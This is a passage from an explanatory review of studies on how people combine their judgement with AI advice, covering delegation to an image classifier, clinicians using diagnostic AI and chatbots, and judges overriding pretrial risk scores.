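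The researchers also calculated what would happen if the classifier delegated. It classified a photograph itself if its confidence was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. For the other photographs, the calculation used the answers of a third group of people. This is a simple form of *routing*, in which a rule sends each case to the person or the AI, so the person doesn't have to judge which is better.

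| Who decides | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| People alone | 71.7% |
| Classifier alone | 77.0% |
| People, who can delegate to the classifier | 74.0% |
| Classifier, which can delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Oracle ceiling | 89.9% |

Being able to delegate didn't make people significantly more accurate, and they would have done better to hand every photograph to the classifier. The classifier came close to the highest possible accuracy by handing people the photographs it was unsure about. With only three of its 146 human partners, it did worse than it would have working alone.

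To find out why people delegated badly, Fügener and colleagues asked another 453 people to rate their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. People were quite willing to use the classifier, and delegated more when they were less certain. But among the harder photographs, which fewer than 70% of people got right, their certainty was almost unrelated to difficulty. The researchers conclude that people lacked *metaknowledge*, an accurate sense of what they know and don't know. Similarly, most of the trivia players' misses came from confidence in a wrong answer.

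Giving people a rule for delegating helped only a little. The researchers advised one group to delegate every photograph they rated below 4, and for another group the software did so automatically. Both groups delegated about a third of the photographs, compared with 13% without the rule. Accuracy rose from 74.8% to 76.7% with the advice and 77.5% with automatic delegation, which is about what the classifier achieved alone.

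People were more often right when they felt certain, though. Without the rule, they correctly classified 43% of the photographs they kept at the lowest certainty rating and 87% at the highest. If people in the automatic group also classified 87% of the photographs they kept correctly, the classifier must have been right on only 59% of the ones it received. Photographs that were hard for people seem to have been hard for the classifier too, so poor metaknowledge may not be the only reason delegating when unsure gained them so little.

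In another experiment, some participants saw the right answer after each photograph. They were right 54.4% of the time, compared with 53.4% for those who didn't. This is only weak evidence that feedback doesn't help, because many participants seem to have made little effort. Half delegated no more than one photograph in 100, although delegating every photograph would have raised their score to 77%.

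### Carrying beliefs from one task to another

The image classifier did only one job, but people use a chatbot for many and have to guess from a few of its answers how well it will do on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

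People did not change their minds for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers looked for pairs where they did, and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their minds. BERT predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

People can badly misjudge whether an AI will answer a question correctly, even after seeing it answer a similar one. Llama 2 correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps. Participants who saw this became more confident that it would get an almost identical question right, but it answered that one incorrectly.

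Vafa and colleagues argue that, for this reason, a more capable model can do worse in use. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, and its users know this. A second model can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who sees the second model's successes and concludes that it can do any maths will get wrong answers when they ask it about single-variable calculus. Users of the first model avoid such errors because they ask it only to do arithmetic.

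The researchers tested this on eight models, using BERT's predictions in place of real users. GPT-4's performance matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally, and worst when wrong answers counted 99 times as much. But it scored 0.379 under the second weighting, and even the top model, the much weaker Alpaca, scored only 0.392. With that weighting, the score is roughly the average doubt people would have about the answers a model gets wrong. They would have given GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61%.

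The score also doesn't measure how many mistakes each model makes. GPT-4 could answer more of the questions, so people relying on it would probably have received fewer wrong answers in total. The comparison suggests that GPT-4's mistakes were no easier to foresee, but it doesn't show that users were better off with Alpaca. All eight models tested are now old.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether people carry beliefs about an AI from one task to the next, in the original experiment behind *The Belief Update Gate*. They scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. Each person did ten cases of each task, with the tasks in random order. For each case, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer without seeing its answer first, and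 then learned the correct answer.

People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. So someone who had just seen it fail at grammar would tend to expect less of it on images, where it was nearly always right. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational. That seems too strict, because an AI that is good at one thing is often good at others, and a new user has little other evidence. But people may carry over too much, since *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that they expect an AI's abilities to be closely related even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

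People were also slow to correct their first impressions. Before each task, participants said how they would change their estimate of the AI's accuracy if its next answer turned out right, and if it turned out wrong. From these replies, Biswas and colleagues calculated how far the estimate should move after each answer under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability:

change = (*f* − *m*) / (*n* + *t*).

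Here *f* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, *m* is the estimate before the answer, and *t* is the number of answers seen, including this one. *n* measures how firmly the person held the original belief. If someone starts at 70% and *n* is 9, the first wrong answer should lower the estimate by 7 points. On average, people changed their estimates by only about half as much as the formula required. Since *n* comes from their own replies, they reacted less than they had said they would.

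People acted on these estimates, delegating more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. How people feel about the result is a poor guide to whether they delegated well. In a small experiment, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found that people who were more comfortable delegating to AI finished with more confidence in their work, although the work was no more valid or complete.

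### Judging whether the AI is faster

An AI can also be worth using because it saves time. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether people know when AI saves them time. They gave people short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist, with a GPT-4o chatbot just below the answer box.

People used the chatbot on 47% of the tasks. A separate group, asked how they would prefer to do the same tasks, chose AI for only 33%. On the easier versions, the figures were 38% and 20%. The time taken did not differ significantly between people who used the chatbot and people who didn't.

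The gap between 33% and 47% doesn't prove that anyone misjudged their own habits, because the two figures come from different people and stating a preference isn't quite the same as predicting what you will do. Some participants also used the chatbot only out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had.

A second experiment gives better evidence that people overestimate how much time AI saves them. People expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,001 people to work with or without the chatbot, and it saved 7.5 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. On the easier tasks, people with the chatbot took 10 seconds longer. Across all tasks, writing the prompts took 49 seconds on average.

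People misjudged the AI, whereas with the photographs they had misjudged themselves. They predicted their unaided times well (99 seconds, compared with an actual 94), but expected a task to take 43 seconds with AI when it took 86.

Using the chatbot didn't correct the mistake. In a third experiment, people who had to use it for the first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two alone. Those who had started with the chatbot were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although on these tasks the people who chose the chatbot took about 7 seconds longer.

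People may have good reasons to use a chatbot that doesn't save time. In the randomised experiment, people with the chatbot reported less mental effort (1.7 compared with 2.4 on a seven-point scale), and the researchers discarded fewer of their answers as wrong or poor (2.3% compared with 4.7%). However, every task was short enough to finish alone in under five minutes. On a task that takes an hour, 49 seconds of typing would hardly matter, and people who expect AI to save time might well be right.

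## Doctors who diagnose with AI advice

Trivia players could often recognise a right answer once they saw it, but a radiologist who disagrees with an AI about a knee scan can only look at the scan again, and may never find out who was right.

Campagner and colleagues used data from seven experiments to see how well clinicians decide whether to trust their own diagnosis or the AI's. In all seven, clinicians first made a diagnosis alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision.

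### Knee scans and bowel lesions

Campagner and colleagues give each decision a three-digit code. The digits stand for the clinician's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In a decision coded 010, for example, the clinician started out wrong, the AI was right, and the clinician stayed wrong.

The table gives the counts for two of the experiments. In one, 12 radiologists judged MRI scans of 120 knee lesions (areas of damaged or abnormal tissue). In the other, 21 endoscopists, who examine the gut with a camera, judged 504 video clips of bowel lesions.

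| Code | What happened | Knee MRI | Bowel lesions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 111 | Right throughout | 947 | 6,464 |
| 101 | Clinician rightly kept their own answer | 202 | 954 |
| 010 | Clinician wrongly kept their own answer | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | Clinician rightly switched to the AI's answer | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | Clinician wrongly switched to the AI's answer | 21 | 540 |
| 001 | Both wrong at first, final decision right | 1 | 245 |
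| 110 | Both right at first, final decision wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 000 | Wrong throughout | 82 | 1,126 |

On the knee scans, the AI was right in 1,242 of the 1,548 decisions, or 80%. The radiologists corrected 202 of its mistakes by overriding it, but they also wrongly overrode 238 of its right answers. In cases where they had initially agreed with the AI, they changed 11 right answers to wrong ones and corrected one mistake. The team therefore made 1,196 right decisions, or 77%, barely more than the 76% the radiologists got right alone. The oracle ceiling was about 95%, so the team had a lot of room to improve.

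The radiologists disagreed with the AI 507 times and kept their own answer in 440 of those cases, but they were almost as likely to keep a wrong answer as a right one. They kept 91% of the right answers that the AI contradicted and 84% of the wrong ones.

The endoscopists deferred to the AI much more often, but they were better at choosing when to do so. When the AI contradicted them, they kept 64% of their right answers and only 23% of their wrong ones. The endoscopists and AI together were right in 80% of decisions, compared with 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the AI alone. Always choosing the right answer when either had it would have raised this to 87%.

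The endoscopists in this team corrected 827 mistakes by switching to the AI's answer, even though the AI was less accurate than they were. The same willingness to switch led them to abandon a right answer in 540 cases, which an auditor would count as over-reliance.

### Three teams out of seven

The main theorem of Campagner and colleagues applies to teams of a clinician and an AI in which the clinician never departs from an answer they share. Such a team is more accurate than either member alone if and only if the clinician is right more often than wrong both when overriding the AI and when switching to its answer.

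Real clinicians sometimes abandon an answer they share with the AI, so the researchers also prove a version of the result that allows for this. In this version, right decisions must outnumber wrong ones by more than the team's net loss from abandoning shared answers, both among overrides and among switches. The endoscopists corrected 245 shared mistakes and spoiled 173 shared right answers, so they gained overall from abandoning shared answers.

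When clinicians switched to the AI's answer, they were right more often than wrong in all seven experiments, and every group did better with the AI than without it. But only three groups using the AI also did better than the AI alone. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Kind of AI | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team | Disagreements in which the clinician was right | Overrides that were right |
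| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 32% | 39% |
| Heartbeat patterns | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 32% | 41% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 43% | 49% |
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 44% | 46% |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | **88%** | 52% | 83% |
| Ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 83% | 80% | **84%** | 55% | 59% |
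| Bowel lesions | Real | 77% | 73% | **80%** | 58% | 79% |

In every row, the clinicians' overrides were right more often than if they had picked disagreements at random. But in four experiments, clinicians with AI advice still made fewer right decisions than the AI alone. In one of the four, on inflammation of the small bowel, the difference was only 21 decisions out of 4,480.

### The dominance trap

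In all four failures, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues use the term *dominance trap* for cases where a strong AI prevents complementarity because people no longer catch its mistakes. They suggest that people who come to rely too much on a good AI stop contributing their own judgement.

This may well happen in hospitals, but it didn't happen in these four experiments. The clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements with the AI. They wrongly rejected the AI's answer about six to eleven times as often as they wrongly accepted it. On bleeding risk, for example, they wrongly kept their own answer 649 times and wrongly switched 75 times.

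A simpler explanation for the failures is that the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and so was right in most of their disagreements, as in the example of 100 yes-or-no cases. In the four failures, the clinicians were right in only 32% to 44% of the disagreements. In the three successes, they were right in more than half, and even a clinician who overrode the AI every time would have met the override condition. No team in the seven experiments beat an AI that was more accurate than the team's clinicians.

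The right remedy depends on what is going wrong. Campagner and colleagues suggest slowing people down, for example by making them commit to a judgement before they see the AI's, but all seven experiments already had people commit first. If clinicians override the AI too often, pushing them harder to think for themselves could make the team perform worse.

Five of the seven AIs were simulated: the clinicians saw advice prepared for the experiment instead of the output of a working program. This may have made the AI's errors harder to spot, because a planted error can fall on any image, whereas a real program might fail on blurred or unusual images, which give a clinician some reason for suspicion. Consistent with this, clinicians' overrides were right most often by far in the two experiments with real AI, at 83% and 79%.

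That is only a hint, since the tasks differed in many other ways and the spinal experiment was tiny. Seven orthopaedists judged 12 X-rays, which would give 84 decisions if each doctor judged each image once. The data contain 288 decisions, so they probably include repeated judgements of the same images. With so few images, the gain of nine percentage points could easily be smaller on a different set.

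### Radiologists with and without AI predictions

Clinicians who have committed to an answer may defend it out of pride. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this in most of their experiment by showing radiologists the AI's prediction from the start. They hired 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and gave them chest X-rays of 324 former patients.

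The researchers independently varied whether an X-ray came with the patient's clinical history and whether it came with AI predictions. The history included information such as laboratory results and the notes of the doctor who had ordered the scan. The predictions came from CheXpert, an academic AI system that uses only the X-ray and gives a probability for each condition. Every radiologist worked under several of the four combinations.

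Thirty-three radiologists each read 60 patients' cases four times, once in each combination. This allowed comparisons of the same radiologist on the same patient, and the readings were at least two weeks apart to keep memory from interfering. Another 35 read 50 patients' cases first without the AI and then with it. The remaining 159 never saw the same patient twice.

For each condition, the radiologist used a slider to estimate how likely it was and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs ("airspace opacity") and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

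Since no definitive test exists for most of these conditions, five experienced chest specialists also read every case, with the patient's history. A condition counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with a panel of experts, and a radiologist who notices something the whole panel missed is marked wrong. The results were similar when the researchers built the answer key in other ways or kept only the clear-cut cases.

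CheXpert agreed with the panel more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Its AUC was 0.85, and a statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' own estimates reached 0.88. The radiologists could in principle have improved a good deal by moving their estimates towards the AI's in the right cases.

With AI predictions, the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average their estimates got no closer to the panel's verdict. The clinical history, which CheXpert wasn't given, brought them 4% closer. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they had the AI's predictions.

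Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The radiologists performed about as well as the hospital doctors who originally diagnosed these patients, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Before starting, they had watched a video, read about CheXpert's record and seen its predictions for 50 example patients.

The average effect of zero combines gains in some cases with losses in others. The predictions helped when CheXpert was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when CheXpert was unsure, and when the radiologist was confident that nothing was wrong. Extra information can't make a person's judgments worse on average if they use it correctly, so the radiologists must have combined it wrongly with what they already knew.

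### Counting the same shadow twice

Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist combines the two sources with a formula:

log(new odds) = *b* × log *R* + *d* × log(own odds).

The odds of a condition are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. *R* is the strength of the AI's evidence, measured as how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. A person who uses both sources correctly has *b* and *d* equal to 1, if *R* counts only what the AI adds to the evidence the person already has.

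The paper estimates that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far less weight (*b* = 0.26) than their own (*d* = 0.88), and calls this *automation neglect*.

On its own, this mistake would only have wasted some of the benefit, because a person who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction. If the evidence changes their decision at all, it changes it for the better. The researchers attributed the harm from AI predictions to a second mistake. The radiologists treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

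Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on the X-ray and puts the probability at 20%. CheXpert's estimate is 40%.

1. Compared with the usual 10%, a prediction of 40% is strong evidence. It raises the odds from 1/9 to 2/3, so *R* is 6.
2. If CheXpert had found something that the radiologist couldn't see, the radiologist should multiply their own odds by 6, which gives a probability of 60%.
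3. But if CheXpert was reacting to the same faint shadow, the radiologist has already counted it, and the estimate should stay near 20%.
4. With the estimated values of *b* and *d*, the radiologist ends up at 32%.

In step 3, the right estimate could be lower than 20%. If CheXpert usually gives 80% to shadows that turn out to matter, a prediction of only 40% makes it less likely that this shadow matters. In the data, when CheXpert's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, although using the information correctly would have lowered them.

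The two mistakes partly cancel each other out in this example. If a trainer told the radiologist to trust the AI more but didn't explain the overlap, the estimate would move from 32% towards 60%, further from the right answer.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the explanation by grouping readings by how ignoring the overlap would affect them. The last column shows how much further the radiologists' estimates were from the panel's verdict with AI predictions than without them. Across all groups, the average distance was about 0.22.

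| If the radiologist ignores the overlap, the AI moves them | Share of readings | Change in distance from the panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the right direction, and no further than it should | 25% | −0.095 |
| In the right direction, but further than it should | 52% | +0.032 |
| In the wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their share of readings, these changes add up to almost exactly zero, because small losses in three quarters of readings offset the large gains radiologists got from the AI in the other quarter.

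This explanation describes how the radiologists behaved but doesn't prove how they reasoned. They may have had a wrong idea of how CheXpert works and reasoned correctly from it. The cause makes no difference to the hospital, but it might matter for training, because a wrong idea about a program should be easier to correct than a general habit of counting evidence twice.

### Giving some cases wholly to one side

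If showing radiologists the AI's prediction often does harm, a hospital could show it less often. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how a hospital should best use CheXpert's prediction for each X-ray to choose between letting the AI decide, asking a radiologist who sees the prediction, and asking one who doesn't. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's is free. They estimated from the radiologists' choices that a false alarm is half as bad as a missed diagnosis.

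For airspace opacity, who should decide depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. Below about $100, the AI should decide almost every case, but few people would put the cost of a missed pneumonia that low. At very high costs, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction.

This is because CheXpert does best in the same cases where it helps radiologists most. When it is confident that a condition is absent, its predictions make radiologists more accurate, but CheXpert alone is more accurate still. When it is unsure, radiologists are more accurate than CheXpert, and they do better without its prediction than with it. The pair is therefore the best choice in very few cases. The simulations described earlier, in which people and machines had overlapping information, suggested the same.

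Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the four researchers, and the physician Eric Topol argued for separate roles in a 2025 editorial. RSNA, the radiologists' society that published it, quotes Rajpurkar as saying the profession is "stuck between distrust and dependence".

Some of the argument's assumptions may not hold. The policy handles one condition at a time, but a patient may have several. If the AI clears the lungs but a radiologist has to look at the heart anyway, the case still needs a human reading. Radiologists might also behave differently once they know that the hospital sends them only the cases the AI is unsure about, a question the researchers leave to later work.

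The policy is also designed for radiologists who combine evidence badly. If they combined it correctly, the hospital should show them the AI's prediction in many more cases, though the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone even if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000. The case for separation would therefore be weaker if training could teach radiologists to combine evidence correctly, and the experiment gave them no feedback to learn from.

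Radiologists also varied in how well they used the AI's advice. On average, 48% of them became more accurate with it. Experience and unaided accuracy were poor predictors of who would benefit. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that a better predictor was whether radiologists had a realistic idea of their own accuracy, and those who did gained more. The people who sorted photographs in the delegation experiments seemed to lack this self-knowledge.

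### Two years of use in a hospital system

Outside the laboratory, radiologists have years to get used to an AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The data cover more than 100,000 scans.

At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. When the AI found no clot, they agreed with it 97% of the time over the whole period.

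The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, as players of the box-sorting game did, or they may equally have got tired of disagreeing with it. Agreement rates look the same in both cases. To distinguish them, we would need to know how many of the rejected flags were real clots, both early and late. Patients' mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, but disagreements between the radiologist and the AI probably affect few patients' survival, so harm or benefit to a small number could easily go unnoticed.

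The radiologists also varied widely, with some rejecting half of the clots the AI flagged and others accepting nearly all of them. Unless the two groups were seeing very different patients, at least one was misjudging the AI.

### Physicians with a chatbot

An image classifier produces a prediction for every scan, but a chatbot answers only what the physician asks, so how well the physician and chatbot perform together also depends on whether and how the physician asks.

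Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial that made many researchers doubt whether physicians would benefit much from systems like GPT-4. Fifty physicians worked through written descriptions of difficult cases. All of them had their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Raters who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis.

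| Who worked on the cases | Median score |
| --- | --- |
| Physicians with reference sources | 74% |
| Physicians with reference sources and GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

After adjustment, GPT-4 raised the physicians' scores by 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, but this estimate is also imprecise (interval 2 to 30) because the study had only 50 physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with GPT-4 took 519 seconds per case and the others 565, a difference that could be due to chance.

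Most of GPT-4's advantage disappeared when a physician was in charge of it. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians might have written poor prompts, clung to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial tested none of these explanations, as *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, and they call for different remedies. Only physicians who saw the right answer and rejected it would have failed to recognise the better judge, which resembles what the radiologists did with the knee scans. Those who asked the wrong question would never have seen the right answer.

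Newer models are more accurate than GPT-4, which is now several generations old, but greater accuracy doesn't solve the problem if physicians dismiss correct suggestions.

People who know less may find it easier to follow the AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports a trial in which 68 students diagnosed patients with diseases of the joints and immune system. Students with a language model listed the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, and those without one did so in 32.4%. One patient had granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, which 85% of the students with a language model recognised and none of the others did.

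This is a very large case of augmentation, but it doesn't necessarily mean the students judged the model's answers better than physicians did. A student who has no idea what is wrong with the patient has no answer of their own to defend, and the trivia players nearly always adopted an AI's answer when they had none. The trial also scored only the diagnosis, while Goh and colleagues scored the reasoning too, so the two gains aren't directly comparable.

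The form of the advice may also matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several forms on radiology cases. Physicians who saw a language model's standard answer were right 5.0 percentage points more often than physicians without advice, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were right 2.5 points more often. Both differences could be due to chance. A list does have a drawback, since the physician still has to choose among the diagnoses.

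### Microsoft's system against physicians

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system of several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis. The system starts with a short description of the complaint and has to ask for everything else. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), reported that the system was about four times as accurate as experienced physicians.

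The 2026 study used two sets of cases. The harder set came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes cases unusually difficult to diagnose. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the results.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians with reference materials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 304 very hard published cases | 83.2% | 36.1% |
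| 325 emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

Most of the system's lead came from the underlying language model. According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, GPT-5 with a short prompt correctly diagnosed 78.9% of the hard cases. Discussion among agents added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost of tests by about $3,000 per case.

The comparison puts the physicians at a disadvantage because they were generalists working alone, whereas hospitals usually refer such cases to specialists or teams. Some answers marked wrong, on both sides, may also have been right. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13. But these flaws can't fully explain a lead of 47 percentage points on the hard cases.

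The study measured MAI-DxO and the physicians separately, so it can't show whether a physician who used the system would have scored above 83%, near 36% or somewhere in between.

The two scores suggest how hard it would be for the physician to add anything. If the system and the physicians made their errors independently, only the system would be right in 53% of the hard cases, and only the physician in 6%. The oracle ceiling would be 89%. To get from 83% towards 89%, the physician would have to identify the one disagreement in ten where they were right, and defer to the system in the other nine. The radiologists with the knee scans could have correctly overruled the AI in 44% of their disagreements, and they still scored below it.

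Specialists would have a better chance of making the right diagnosis, and a physician at the bedside can notice things that aren't in the file. Microsoft plans to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The patients will talk to MAI-DxO alongside their normal treatment, and the researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. That study, too, won't test how well doctors and the AI work together.

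## Judges who override risk scores

American judges have worked with algorithmic recommendations for years, so researchers can study their overrides in real cases. Much of this research is about *pretrial release*. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the person may go home until the trial. The judge can release the person on a promise to come back, add conditions such as regular check-ins, require money as security (cash bail), or keep the person in jail.

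### What the score predicts and what the judge knows

A pretrial *risk score* predicts how likely a person is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. According to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to produce a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another for a new arrest, and a warning flag for violent crime. A local formula turns these into a recommendation, which the judge can override.

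The judge also sees information that the score leaves out, such as the arresting officer's account or a note that the defendant may be a threat to a witness. Such a fact may be a good reason to override the score, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, or it may only seem like one to the judge.

### The outcomes that jail hides

Judges get poor feedback on these decisions. A person in jail can't skip court or commit a crime in the city, so a judge who jails somebody never finds out whether it was necessary. If a judge wrongly believes that people without a phone number rarely turn up in court and jails them all, none of them can prove the judge wrong. Players of the box-sorting game, by contrast, lost 16 cents as soon as they accepted a wrong label.

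Researchers can't see these outcomes either, a difficulty they call the *selective labels problem*. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) had to deal with it in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* to produce their influential estimate that an algorithm could outperform bail judges.

In a later study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who jailed 17% of defendants. Nobody could observe how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 98% (if all of those defendants would have stayed out of trouble) to zero (if none would have). That range is too wide to be useful, so the researchers had to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved.

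### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

The city's algorithm is a simple points system that gives each defendant one score for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone with the highest new-arrest score, about 16% of cases. The data cover 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

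Some judges may override the algorithm only because they are stricter or more lenient than its designers. Angelova and colleagues wanted to measure skill at prediction instead, so they compared each judge with the algorithm as follows:

1. They take the judge's release rate, say 85 out of 100 people, and suppose that the algorithm releases the 85 with the lowest scores.
2. They count how many of the people the judge released missed court or were arrested again. This is the judge's *misconduct rate*.
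3. They estimate the same rate for the algorithm's 85. Some of these people went to jail, but the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so other judges released similar people.
4. To make this estimate, they plot each judge's release rate for low-scoring defendants against the misconduct rate among those released. They then extend the line to the point where a judge would release all of them.

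A judge who ranks people by risk exactly as the algorithm does will have the same misconduct rate the algorithm would have if it were equally strict. A higher rate means the judge's overrides made the choice of people worse.

On average, defendants' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Their 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies* gives the same two figures.

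The 2023 paper also estimates that 69% of judges would have had a lower misconduct rate if they had released the same number of people at random. This estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. It depends on another estimate, that 14.7% of defendants would have missed court or been arrested if the judges had released everybody. The actual rate among released people was 15.9%. Together, these figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed people would have missed court or been arrested, so the judges were jailing people who were lower risk than those they released.

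That is possible, but a small error in the line would remove the paradox. If the true figure for everybody were 16%, which is well within the margin of error, the jailed people would have been about as risky as the others.

The estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm is more robust. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and considered the best and worst outcomes for everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse. A more sophisticated algorithm would have outperformed 95% of judges.

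### What the better judges did differently

Ten percent of 62 judges is about six people, and the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify them. To study the differences, Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups. The stronger group contains every judge whose chance of being worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it probably includes some who were worse. On average, this group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 percentage points above it.

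Judges' first cases helped predict how they did in later ones, so these differences weren't just luck. When a judge's first cases predicted a misconduct rate one point further above the algorithm's, the judge did about 0.7 points worse in later cases.

The stronger judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones did, and the people whose scores they overrode had similar scores and criminal histories. Experience, political affiliation and having a law degree made no significant difference to which group a judge was in. Former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group, but this result was only just statistically significant and the researchers tested several other characteristics, so it may be due to chance.

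To find out why the groups differed, the researchers trained a program to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two imitations had almost identical misconduct rates. The stronger judges did better than their imitation, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that both groups used the algorithm's facts similarly, but only the stronger judges benefited from information the algorithm lacked.

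The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They gave too little weight to pretrial officers' warnings, about a threat to a witness for example, even though these warnings did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges attached more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

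The weaker judges also seem to have reacted more to shocking but irrelevant cases. After they heard the case of a person accused of committing a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. Chance could just barely explain the difference between the groups, but the reaction makes sense because judges sometimes see that a release ended terribly and never see that a detention was unnecessary.

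Better prediction may not fully explain the stronger judges' advantage. They more often ordered drug and alcohol conditions (by 9 percentage points) and supervision (by 13), while the weaker judges more often required money bail (by 10). If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, some judges may have had low misconduct rates because of the conditions they set, regardless of how well they chose whom to release.

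### A randomised trial in Dane County

The judges in that city always had the algorithm's recommendation, so the study can't show how they would have decided without it. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this by showing the judge the PSA's scores and recommendation in a random half of cases. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a person go without paying a deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial.

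| Judge's decision | PSA's recommendation | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54% | 57% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 21% | 17% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9% | 7% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 16% | 18% |

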